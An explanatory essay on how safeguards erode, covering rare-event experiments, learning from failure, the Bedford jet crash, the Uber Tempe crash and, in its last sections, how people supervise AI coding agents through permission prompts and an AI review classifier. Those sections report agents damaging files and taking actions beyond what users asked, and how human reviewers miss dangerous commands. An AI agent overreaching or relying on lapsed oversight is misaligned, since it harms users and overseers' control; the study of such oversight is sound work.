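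The first O-ring damage, in 1981, more closely resembled the surge that nobody had seen before. Engineers learned that a ring could survive some erosion, but also that hot gas could reach it. An engineer who took in only the first lesson could be right about the ring and still underestimate the danger of the next flight.

### Why people underweight rare events they learn about from experience

Near misses are noticeable, but much of what people know about a hazard comes from ordinary days when it did not appear. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested how people choose when they have to learn the odds this way.

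One hundred students at the Technion, a university in Israel, chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons. Each click on a button drew one result from a hidden gamble, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each problem. The table gives the share who chose the option with the rare outcome. The last column includes only students in the button group who drew the rare outcome at least as often as expected from its probability.

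| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Read the odds | Learned by clicking | Clicked and met the rare outcome often enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4, with a 20% chance of nothing | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% | 1 of 1 |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% | 6 of 13 |
| Lose 4, with a 20% chance of losing nothing | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% | Nobody |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% | 5 of 7 |
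| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% | 4 of 6 |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% | 2 of 6 |

The second row most resembles a decision about a safeguard. The certain loss of 3 is like the steady cost of an inspection, and the possible loss of 32 is like the accident it prevents. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. The difference between the groups was in the same direction on every problem and averaged 36 percentage points. Students who relied on experience chose as if they gave rare events, good or bad, too little weight.

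Most of this gap seems to come from what the students happened to see. They clicked a median of only 15 times per problem, split between two buttons, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds predicted. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw that win. This can happen without any errors in reasoning. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some event, about 392 of them will see it less often than expected and 323 more often. The imbalance is larger for rarer events. If the chance is 1 in 100, about 82% of people will never see the event in 20 draws. Similarly, most plants with a small risk of an explosion have records that make them look safer than they are, while a few unlucky ones look more dangerous.

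The last column roughly shows what remains once this is removed. On the three problems with a rare win, students who had met the rare prize often enough chose the option offering it in 11 of 19 cases (58%). The average among those who had read the odds was 59%, so the gap disappears. On the problem with the rare loss, the gap shrinks from 36 percentage points to 10. These groups are very small, and the comparison makes the gap look smaller than it should, because many of these students had met the rare event more often than its true odds would predict. Someone who draws a 1 in 40 prize once in ten clicks has seen it at four times its real rate.

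Researchers have disagreed about the remainder ever since. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions: Beyond Sample Error*, Barron and Ursino (2013) report that Craig Fox and Liat Hadar (2006) attributed the gap to sampling error, meaning that small samples tend to contain too few rare events. As their subtitle indicates, Barron and Ursino think sampling error explains only part of the gap.

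One possible reason people neglect rare events is that they give too much weight to recent results. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half and used the average payoff in each to predict the student's choice. The earlier half predicted 59% of choices correctly and the later half 75%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so people who favour recent results would tend to neglect it even after a large sample. Favouring them was a mistake in the experiment because the odds behind each button never changed, but recent results are often a better guide than old ones in a plant where equipment wears out and staff leave.

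The students also had little reason to keep clicking. Each point was worth two cents, so the better option in any pair was worth at most 0.4 cents more on average, and stopping after 15 clicks was sensible. Relying on such a small sample becomes dangerous when the rare outcome could kill someone, but nobody can run repeated trials to find out how often a refinery explodes.

Two differences limit what this experiment can show about hazardous work. Its "rare" events had chances of between 2.5% and 20%, far higher than most disasters, and engineers usually have both an analysis of the risk and their own experience of the system. Even then, experience may outweigh the analysis. In later experiments, people repeatedly chose between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, and saw the result each time. At first they preferred the certain loss, but in fewer than five rounds they came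 to favour the gamble. Reading the odds may also help little when a hazard is very rare. Slovic and colleagues' imaginary farmers, for example, declined to insure against a 1 in 500 chance of ruin.

### Do organisations learn more from failure than from success?

An organisation could correct for its members' short memories by keeping records, holding inquiries and employing people who remember the last accident. The best-known test of whether organisations do this is Madsen and Desai's *Failing to learn* (2010), which examined orbital launches around the world from 1957 to 2004. Failed launches make unusually good data because they are hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

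Madsen and Desai counted each organisation's past successes and failures and estimated how each count was related to the outcome of the organisation's next launch. They concluded that organisations learned more from failure than from success, and retained what they learned from failure for longer. The size of a failure and the organisation's earlier experience also affected how much it learned. If this is right, an organisation learns little during a long run of successes and gradually forgets what it learned before.

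However, this kind of calculation can show learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates this with a long random sequence of successes and occasional failures. In the stretch before the first failure, the count of past successes keeps rising, so the failure comes when the count is highest. The same is true of each completed stretch between later failures. Past successes therefore appear to make failure more likely. Because the true failure rate is constant, an opposite effect must offset this one, so past failures appear to prevent failure. The result looks like complacency after success and learning after failure, even though the outcomes are random.

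The running totals also violate an assumption of the usual tests of statistical significance, so chance results appear significant far too often. Raising the failure rate in the simulations did not remove the problem, so the fairly high failure rate of rockets would not by itself prevent it in launch data.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applies the standard method to 41,704 American liver transplants, counting a death within a day of surgery as a failure. Each earlier death at a hospital appeared to cut the next patient's risk by about 0.17 percentage points. When a computer assigned the deaths at random, each one appeared to cut the risk by about twice as much, 0.35 points, although no learning was possible.

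Testing whether a recent failure predicts the next result is safer than using running totals. Applied to about 111,600 transplants, this test gave no direct evidence of learning. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day rose from roughly 1.1% to 1.8%, though the true figure could be between 1% and 2.5%. The first death did not necessarily cause the second, because a shortage of experienced staff could raise the risk for both patients.

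This does not refute the launch study. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists it among studies that used similar methods but does not reanalyse its data, and accepts that some earlier results may have avoided the problem because their methods differed. A launch failure can also stop flights for months while investigators look for the cause and engineers change the design, whereas a surgical team may operate again within days. A test that looks at the next few patients would miss an improvement that took a year. On this evidence, it is reasonable to believe that organisations sometimes learn from failure, but the claim that they learn more from it than from success is much less secure.

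In at least one study, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino (2013) found the opposite. Heart surgeons' own past successes predicted better results, while their own past failures predicted worse ones. The distortion from running totals pushes results the other way, so it is unlikely to have produced this finding, but the significance tests could still be unreliable.

Interviews and observation also give reason to doubt that organisations learn easily. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations handle mistakes, asked executives what share of their firms' failures deserved blame, and they usually answered 2–5%. When she asked what share their firms treated as blameworthy, they said 70–90%. She concluded that many failures go unreported, so nobody learns from them. A near miss is even easier to keep quiet about, because it leaves no damage to explain.

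Organisations that do learn may later forget. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) described drug firms as alternating between learning and forgetting after serious errors. UT Austin News' *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to do Better Remembering Lessons* (2016) likewise argues that other organisations, as well as NASA, forget the lessons of their failures.

People may pay less attention to an old failure because they have fixed its cause, rather than because they have forgotten it. NASA redesigned the booster joint after 1986, and its engineers could reasonably worry less about O-rings once the new design had proved reliable, but the redesign gave them no reason to worry less about foam.

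## How often relaxed safeguards end in an accident

Nearly every case of drift described so far ended in deaths. Researchers studied the O-rings, the waste heap at Aberfan and the helicopter route in Washington because people had died, and then worked back from the accidents to the relaxed safeguards. A team that skips a check for thirty years without harm gets no public inquiry. Cases chosen this way can show how a relaxed safeguard leads to an accident, but not how often it does.

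### Choosing cases by how they ended

Statisticians call studying only the accidents "selecting on the outcome". Suppose that 900 of 1,000 plants have relaxed some rule and the other 100 have not. Nine of the relaxed plants and one of the strict ones have an accident, so the risk is 1% in both groups. Someone who reads only the ten accident reports will find relaxed rules in nine of them and may wrongly conclude that relaxing the rule makes accidents more likely. To see that the risk is equal, they would also need to know how many of the 990 plants without accidents had relaxed the rule.

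Hindsight bias adds to the problem. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account had several possible endings, and he told some people which one had supposedly happened. Those people rated that ending as more likely than people who were told no ending did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Different groups heard different endings, so the effect did not depend on the real one being easy to foresee.

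An investigator who knows that a plant exploded sees a memo about a leaking valve as a clear warning, but would see it as ordinary maintenance if the plant had never exploded. Using documents written before the accident, as Vaughan did, reduces this problem, but the researcher still knows about the accident when choosing which pages matter.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) drew on the Challenger launch, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented all three thoroughly. They acknowledge that their cases show how such processes work, "not how often they end in failure".

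### What 33 studies can and cannot show

Collecting more studies does not remove the problem if most of them start from accidents. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four academic databases for papers on the normalisation of deviance or of risk. They found 147 and kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries, including healthcare, oil and gas, rail and aviation. The papers they left out included 20 that they could not obtain in full and four that discussed only the Space Shuttle disasters.

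By the reviewers' descriptions, 13 of the 33 papers are conceptual and collect no new data. Another 14 are case studies or analyses of accidents, incidents and malpractice claims, so they mostly start with something that went wrong. Two are literature reviews. Only four rely mainly on observing or interviewing people at work, and one of those also uses accident reports.

The papers broadly agree on a cycle in which people get used to a risk, depart from procedure, suffer no harm and then depart further. Production pressure, badly designed procedures, tolerant managers and the habits of the work group keep the cycle going, and a prompt response to near misses can interrupt it. Of the 14 healthcare papers, 11 discussed production pressure but only three discussed people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries. This may reflect a real difference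 between the industries or only a difference in what the papers cover.

Agreement among these papers is weak evidence that the cycle is common. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the quality of the papers, because the usual tools do not suit conceptual papers and case studies. They also included only papers that discussed normalisation of deviance or of risk, so their review could hardly have found an industry without these dynamics. Barkett and colleagues nonetheless cite the review as finding consistent evidence of them in every industry it covered, and take this as a sign that they arise wherever organisations manage risk under competitive pressure.

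The review therefore cannot show how many teams drift, or how many of those teams come to harm. According to Sedlar and colleagues, one of the 33 papers, on the oil and gas industry, states that shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems.

### The Gulfstream crash at Bedford

To estimate the danger of relaxing a safeguard, researchers need to know how often people relax it without an accident. Researchers have such a count for the safeguard that two pilots skipped at Bedford, Massachusetts, on the night of 31 May 2014. Their Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, killing all seven people aboard.

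The pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces on the wings and tail still while the aircraft is parked so that wind cannot damage them. The aircraft cannot lift off with the lock on. The checklists told the crew to release it when starting the engines, then to move the elevators, ailerons and rudder through their full range. The pilots did neither. The second step, the flight-control check, would have shown at once that the surfaces were stuck.

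An onboard recorder held data from 176 take-offs over nine months, all by the same two pilots. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), they made a complete check before two of these take-offs and a partial check before 16. They had therefore taken off 157 times without any check before the flight that killed them.

The checks also became rarer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists some kind of check before eight of the first 14 take-offs, four of the next 33 and six of the last 129. The pilots made only two complete checks, both within the first 14 take-offs.

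This looks like drift, but the recording starts about six years after the pilots began flying the aircraft, and they may have dropped and resumed the check in that time. Both took refresher training in September 2013, soon after the recording starts, which could explain some of the early checks. A pilot who had flown with one of them several years earlier remembered him making a complete check before every flight. He may have become less careful since then, or been more careful with a stranger.

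The NTSB thought drift had probably played a part, though it acknowledged it had little hard evidence of the pilots' reasons. The two flew almost entirely with each other. Pilots at a large airline often fly with new colleagues and have to work in a standard way, whereas a fixed pair can drift from procedure without either noticing. One of the two was also responsible for making sure the company's pilots followed procedures. The company had passed an outside safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not watch the crew fly.

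The crash required other failures besides the skipped check. A mechanical interlock should have stopped the pilots from moving the throttles more than about 6 degrees with the gust lock on. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times as far. The FAA had approved the interlock's design from drawings, without a functional test. The pilots also continued after the throttles met resistance. They could have stopped on the paved surface if they had abandoned the take-off within about 11 seconds of realising that the lock was on.

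### The danger of one skipped check

After the crash, the NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to find out how often other crews skipped the check. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 22,458 flights (15.6%) and no check before 2,923 (2.0%), so nearly 18% of flights did not comply with the manufacturers' instructions.

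The Bedford crew crashed once in 158 take-offs without a check. If that rate were typical, the 2,923 unchecked flights in the NBAA's data would have produced about 18 crashes, but the NBAA mentions none. Assuming there were none, the rule of three puts the risk of a crash below about 1 in 970 per unchecked take-off. The Bedford rate is misleadingly high because investigators examined that crew's habits only after the crash.

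Including the partial checks would lower the upper bound to about 1 in 8,500, but this would be a mistake for the gust lock. It holds all three sets of controls, so a pilot who tried to move any one of them would probably have discovered the lock.

The true risk is probably far below 1 in 970. Suppose, for illustration, that business aircraft make two million flights a year, that 2% of them have no check, and that a crash like Bedford's happens once in ten years. Then about 1 in 400,000 unchecked take-offs would end in such a crash.

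This average may hide large differences between crews. The aircraft in the NBAA's data made about 380 flights each, so eight aircraft whose crews never did the check could account for all 2,923 unchecked flights. A crew that habitually ignores checklists is also more likely to leave the lock on, so each check it skips is more dangerous than a single lapse by a careful crew. The data probably under-represent such crews, because they come only from operators that record and analyse their flights. According to the NBAA, about 1% of business aircraft operators had a programme to do this, and the company that operated the Bedford aircraft was not one of them.

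### Why a rare danger can still justify the check

By the break-even rule, a check that prevents a crash on 1 flight in 400,000 is still worth making if it is cheap enough. Suppose a crash that kills seven people costs $80 million, and the check costs $5 in fuel and crew time. The check then saves an average of $200 per flight, or forty times its cost. Yet a crew making 200 flights a year could expect to wait 2,000 years for a flight on which the check prevented a crash.

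The low figure also depends on the other safeguards. A pilot who knew about the interlock could reasonably have expected the throttles to give a clear warning if the lock was still on. The interlock had never worked as intended on the aircraft investigators tested, so the check mattered more than pilots had reason to believe.

Selection on the outcome is therefore a good objection to the claim that drift usually ends in disaster, but a much weaker objection to keeping a safeguard that takes a few seconds, because even a very small chance of a crash can justify that effort.

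### Measuring departures on ordinary flights

Some researchers avoid the selection problem by measuring departures from procedure before anything goes wrong. In a line operations safety audit, observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights and record the difficulties crews meet and the errors they make. The NTSB cites audits of more than 20,000 flights between 1996 and 2013 that found at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of flights. Airline crashes are so rare that almost all flights with such departures must end safely.

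Some rules are broken almost every time they apply. Most airlines tell crews to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too high or too fast. The NTSB cites data showing that crews continue 97% of these approaches.

But the audits also link deliberate departures with other errors. Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, reports that crews who deliberately departed from procedure were two to three times as likely to make unintentional errors or to mishandle a threat to the flight. Figures published by the Flight Safety Foundation give the averages:

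| Deliberate departures on the flight | Average number of unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

All three groups faced about the same number of threats, so difficult conditions do not easily explain the difference, but general carelessness might. A pilot who skips a checklist may be less attentive overall, and forcing that pilot to complete it would then prevent only some of the errors. The audits also count errors rather than accidents, and auditors who observe a crew only once cannot tell whether its standards have slipped. Crews probably behave better when observed, so the true share of flights with a deliberate departure from procedure may be higher than 49%.

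Comparing accident flights with ordinary ones would give a more direct estimate of the danger. The NTSB describes an earlier study of ten take-off accidents between 1978 and 1990, in which six crews had not started a checklist or had not completed it properly. NASA researchers who watched six airline crews on one type of aircraft reported in 1990 that two had not performed all their checklists. If a third of all crews neglected checklists, compared with six of the ten accident crews, then neglecting them would roughly triple the risk of an accident. But with samples of only ten and six crews, chance could easily produce such a difference.

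### What would count against the theory

The argument about drift combines the claim that standards slip during a run of success with the claim that this makes accidents more likely. Either claim could be false even if the other is true.

If the claim about slipping standards is right, crews that have no accidents should skip more checks over time, unless someone intervenes. The NBAA's figures offer little support for this. The share of flights with a missing or incomplete check was 17.66% from January 2013 until the NTSB published its final report in September 2015, and 17.58% in the three months afterwards. The highest monthly figure, 21.99%, came early, in June 2013. These averages could hide some crews slipping while others improved.

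The share of flights with no check at all followed a different course. It averaged 2.80% before the crash and 1.47% after it, then rose to 2.03% by the end of 2015. At least some of the fall came before the crash, since the share had been 6.29% in January 2013. The crash may still have frightened pilots into checking, until they forgot about it.

The claim that departing from procedure is dangerous would be doubtful if teams that did so had no more accidents or near misses than similar teams that followed it. The airline audits suggest that teams that depart from procedure do at least make more errors. Dekker's theory is harder to test this way because it fits almost any accident.

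Researchers also need a way to tell drift from justified learning. Barkett and colleagues propose looking at what prompts an organisation to revise its safety policies. If revisions follow new safety information, the organisation is probably learning, and if they follow competitors' moves, it is probably drifting. This test could have wrongly classed NASA as learning, because NASA raised its limit on O-ring damage after new measurements and laboratory tests. It would work better if researchers also checked whether the new information showed that the hazard had shrunk.

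Flight recorders could provide much of the missing evidence about slipping standards. The NTSB found it relatively simple to detect a control check in recorded data, so an operator could track each pair of pilots from their first flight together and see whether they did the checks less often over time, before any accident.

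## People supervising automation that rarely fails

The pilots at Bedford skipped a check they were supposed to make by hand. When a machine does most of the work, a person's main job may be to watch it and step in if something goes wrong. People can neglect that job while they are at their posts and appear to be following every rule.

Automation complacency is the tendency of people to monitor an automated system less well when it has been reliable so far. Unlike normalisation of deviance, it can develop without anyone accepting, or even noticing, a departure from a standard. It can also develop much faster. NASA's limit on O-ring damage moved over several years, while people in experiments have started to miss a machine's failures within half an hour.

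### Watching a machine while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for faults, and they had to notice when the routine failed to detect one. The routine's reliability stayed high for some people and low for others, and for the rest it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

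After about 20 minutes, people supervising an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some people in the constant-reliability group had the less reliable routine, so a machine's predictability, as well as its reliability, seems to affect how well people notice its failures.

When people only had to watch the systems, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So they could see the failures, and missed them only when they also had to fly an aircraft. Some of this neglect is sensible, because every check on automation that is working takes attention away from flying. It becomes a mistake when people check less often than the automation's failure rate justifies, but the experiment could not show how often they should check.

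*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, reports that experts as well as beginners become complacent and concludes that simple practice does not overcome the problem.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had explained ten years earlier why people are badly suited to this job. Engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to check the computer. A person cannot follow the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep watching for a rare event for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor for them, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings may not help either, because people can copy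 numbers without taking them in.

People who only had to watch did well, but their sessions lasted just half an hour, so their results don't necessarily conflict with her half-hour limit. The routine also failed often enough for the researchers to measure how people responded, whereas a control room may go for months without a serious fault.

Bainbridge was equally worried about what happens after the operator notices a problem. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

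### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss rare things when they are looking straight at them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers screen simulated airport baggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers have since found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

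Reading X-rays differs from the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, in which people watched for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Looking away at the wrong moment therefore cannot explain a miss.

Habit may explain some of the misses. People who nearly always answer "nothing there" get quicker at saying so and may answer before they have finished looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search images for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of them. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention.

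People doing this work also get little evidence when they do it badly. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. Someone who cleared every image without looking would be right more than 99% of the time, and would probably not hear about the mistakes the same day.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but rarity cannot be the only cause of these, because real tumours and hidden weapons are hard to see however often they appear. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn and notes that drivers also become less likely to notice hazards when these are rare.

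### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car and its operator did.

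The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it calculated that a collision was imminent, preventing it would have required harder braking than the designers allowed. They had also programmed it to wait one second before braking in such situations, to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control. After that second, it would not brake at full strength just to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer prevent.

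The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

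The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Nobody had ever reprimanded her, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Her training had included dummies crossing the road outside crosswalks, and she and other operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians doing the same.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars, and argued that a new tablet had made the recording simpler. The NTSB agreed but noted that the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The second person had also helped watch the road and keep the driver attentive.

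Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, and regular checks would probably have found more. Uber fired nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash.

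Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking because their radar might have interfered with Uber's equipment. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Each of Uber's decisions had a technical or commercial reason, but together they made the pedestrian's safety depend on one person watching the road.

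The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. She was breaking a rule her employer had taught her, and she told investigators that her phone had been in her purse, so this was partly a knowing violation. Nobody had reviewed her earlier recordings, so nobody knows whether her attention had declined over those 73 trips or she had watched television from the start. Complacency better explains why such a violation could feel safe and why Uber should have expected it. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors.

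Uber put the second operator back when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor if the person driving looks away from the road for several seconds.

### Developers who stop approving each action

Software developers now supervise AI agents that write and run code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally showed a permission prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could turn the prompts off and let the agent run by itself.

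Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how supervision varied with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

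The first of these trends looks like drift, because users drop a safeguard after a run of good results. Anthropic attributes it to a change in how experienced users supervise. A beginner approves each step and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described four ways of overseeing agents: setting limits in advance, planning together, watching live and reviewing afterwards. Someone who stops approving individual actions may still use any of these.

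The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's explanation less than it seems to. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. A developer can check closely whether the code works while paying little attention to what else the agent is doing.

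Interruptions per turn are also hard to interpret. If experienced users let the agent take more actions in each turn, they could interrupt more turns and still stop a smaller share of its actions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

The figures for automatic approval have problems too. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keener on automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also points out that new users must approve actions manually by default, so part of the rise may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred all along.

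Less checking would be justified if the agent had become safer. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But success here means finishing the task, and an agent can delete something important while doing so. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces, so a developer who reviews only the code could miss them.

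These figures fit both explanations, because Anthropic did not measure whether experienced users were better or worse at catching harmful actions. Anthropic did measure this in its next study, for people approving individual commands.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research firm. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

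Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate of stopping the command also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The fall fits research on complacency and rare targets, but it explains only part of the failure. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command. Something besides repetition must explain those early approvals. Some testers may not have understood what the command would do, and others may have trusted the agent from the start or cared little about files that were not theirs.

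The experiment also does not separate fatigue, where people become too tired or bored to read the prompts, from learned trust, where they conclude from experience that the prompts are harmless. Learned trust can be reasonable up to a point. Someone who started with no idea how common dangerous commands were, and then saw 50 harmless ones, should put the chance that the next is dangerous at about 2%. A break might help a tired tester but would do little for one who had concluded that there was nothing to find. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned testers at random to see the dangerous command early or late. If it did not, differences between the two groups of testers may explain part of the fall.

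Human review would have added little to auto mode in this experiment. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, so using both together would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Similarly, the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail on the same inputs.

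### What users do with permission prompts

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the prompts were safe, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore compares it with how users respond to the agent's plans. They reject 39% of plans, which shows they are willing to say no, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan, because it can be unsuitable without being dangerous.

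The way users configure the product is stronger evidence that they no longer want to read the prompts:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking.
- About 5% of users allowed any command at all. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, because they allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python.
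- The share of users with a standing rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely.

A standing rule takes seconds to write and applies even to commands nobody has thought of yet. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that "always allow" options reduce interruptions but silently widen what the user trusts. It also notes that most products show a bare command on a single line, which tells the user very little.

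*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Some of the people who approved a harmful action therefore had little chance of recognising that it was harmful. Because every report involves damage, the reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

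### When human approval works better

Anthropic sells the product, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome of its experiment. It says that auto mode users at business customers produce about 25% more finished code changes, and it published the experiment's result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It gives enough detail for the result to be taken seriously, but no outside group has repeated the experiment.

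The testers had less at stake than ordinary developers, since they were working outside their own code and nobody's data was at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, so it is hard to tell whether ordinary developers would catch more or less than 13.6%. The results also don't include how often people or auto mode blocked harmless commands. That figure matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands, which would make the review useless.

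Anthropic's data from real use are harder to interpret. The company used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode as well as how many were harmful. Suppose that ten in every thousand sessions go badly in either mode, and that the safety systems flag 100 in every thousand manual sessions and 250 in every thousand automatic ones, including all the bad ones. The harm rates among flagged sessions would then be 10% and 4%, although the two modes were equally dangerous. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

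An independent experiment had a different result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and other everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had an AI model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action.

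Yan's figures imply that people who had to approve each action stopped about 60% of the overreach, compared with about 54% for the AI reviewer and 40% for the standing rules. The groups were too small for the difference between the first two to mean much. Still, human approval did far better than in Anthropic's experiment.

The rare-target effect could explain much of this. Overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's experiment, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among possibly dozens of routine ones. Yan's participants also saw only 18 prompts and did not have to interpret code. Human approval may work tolerably well when prompts are few and clear and fairly often need to be refused. Claude Code's permission prompts did not usually meet those conditions.

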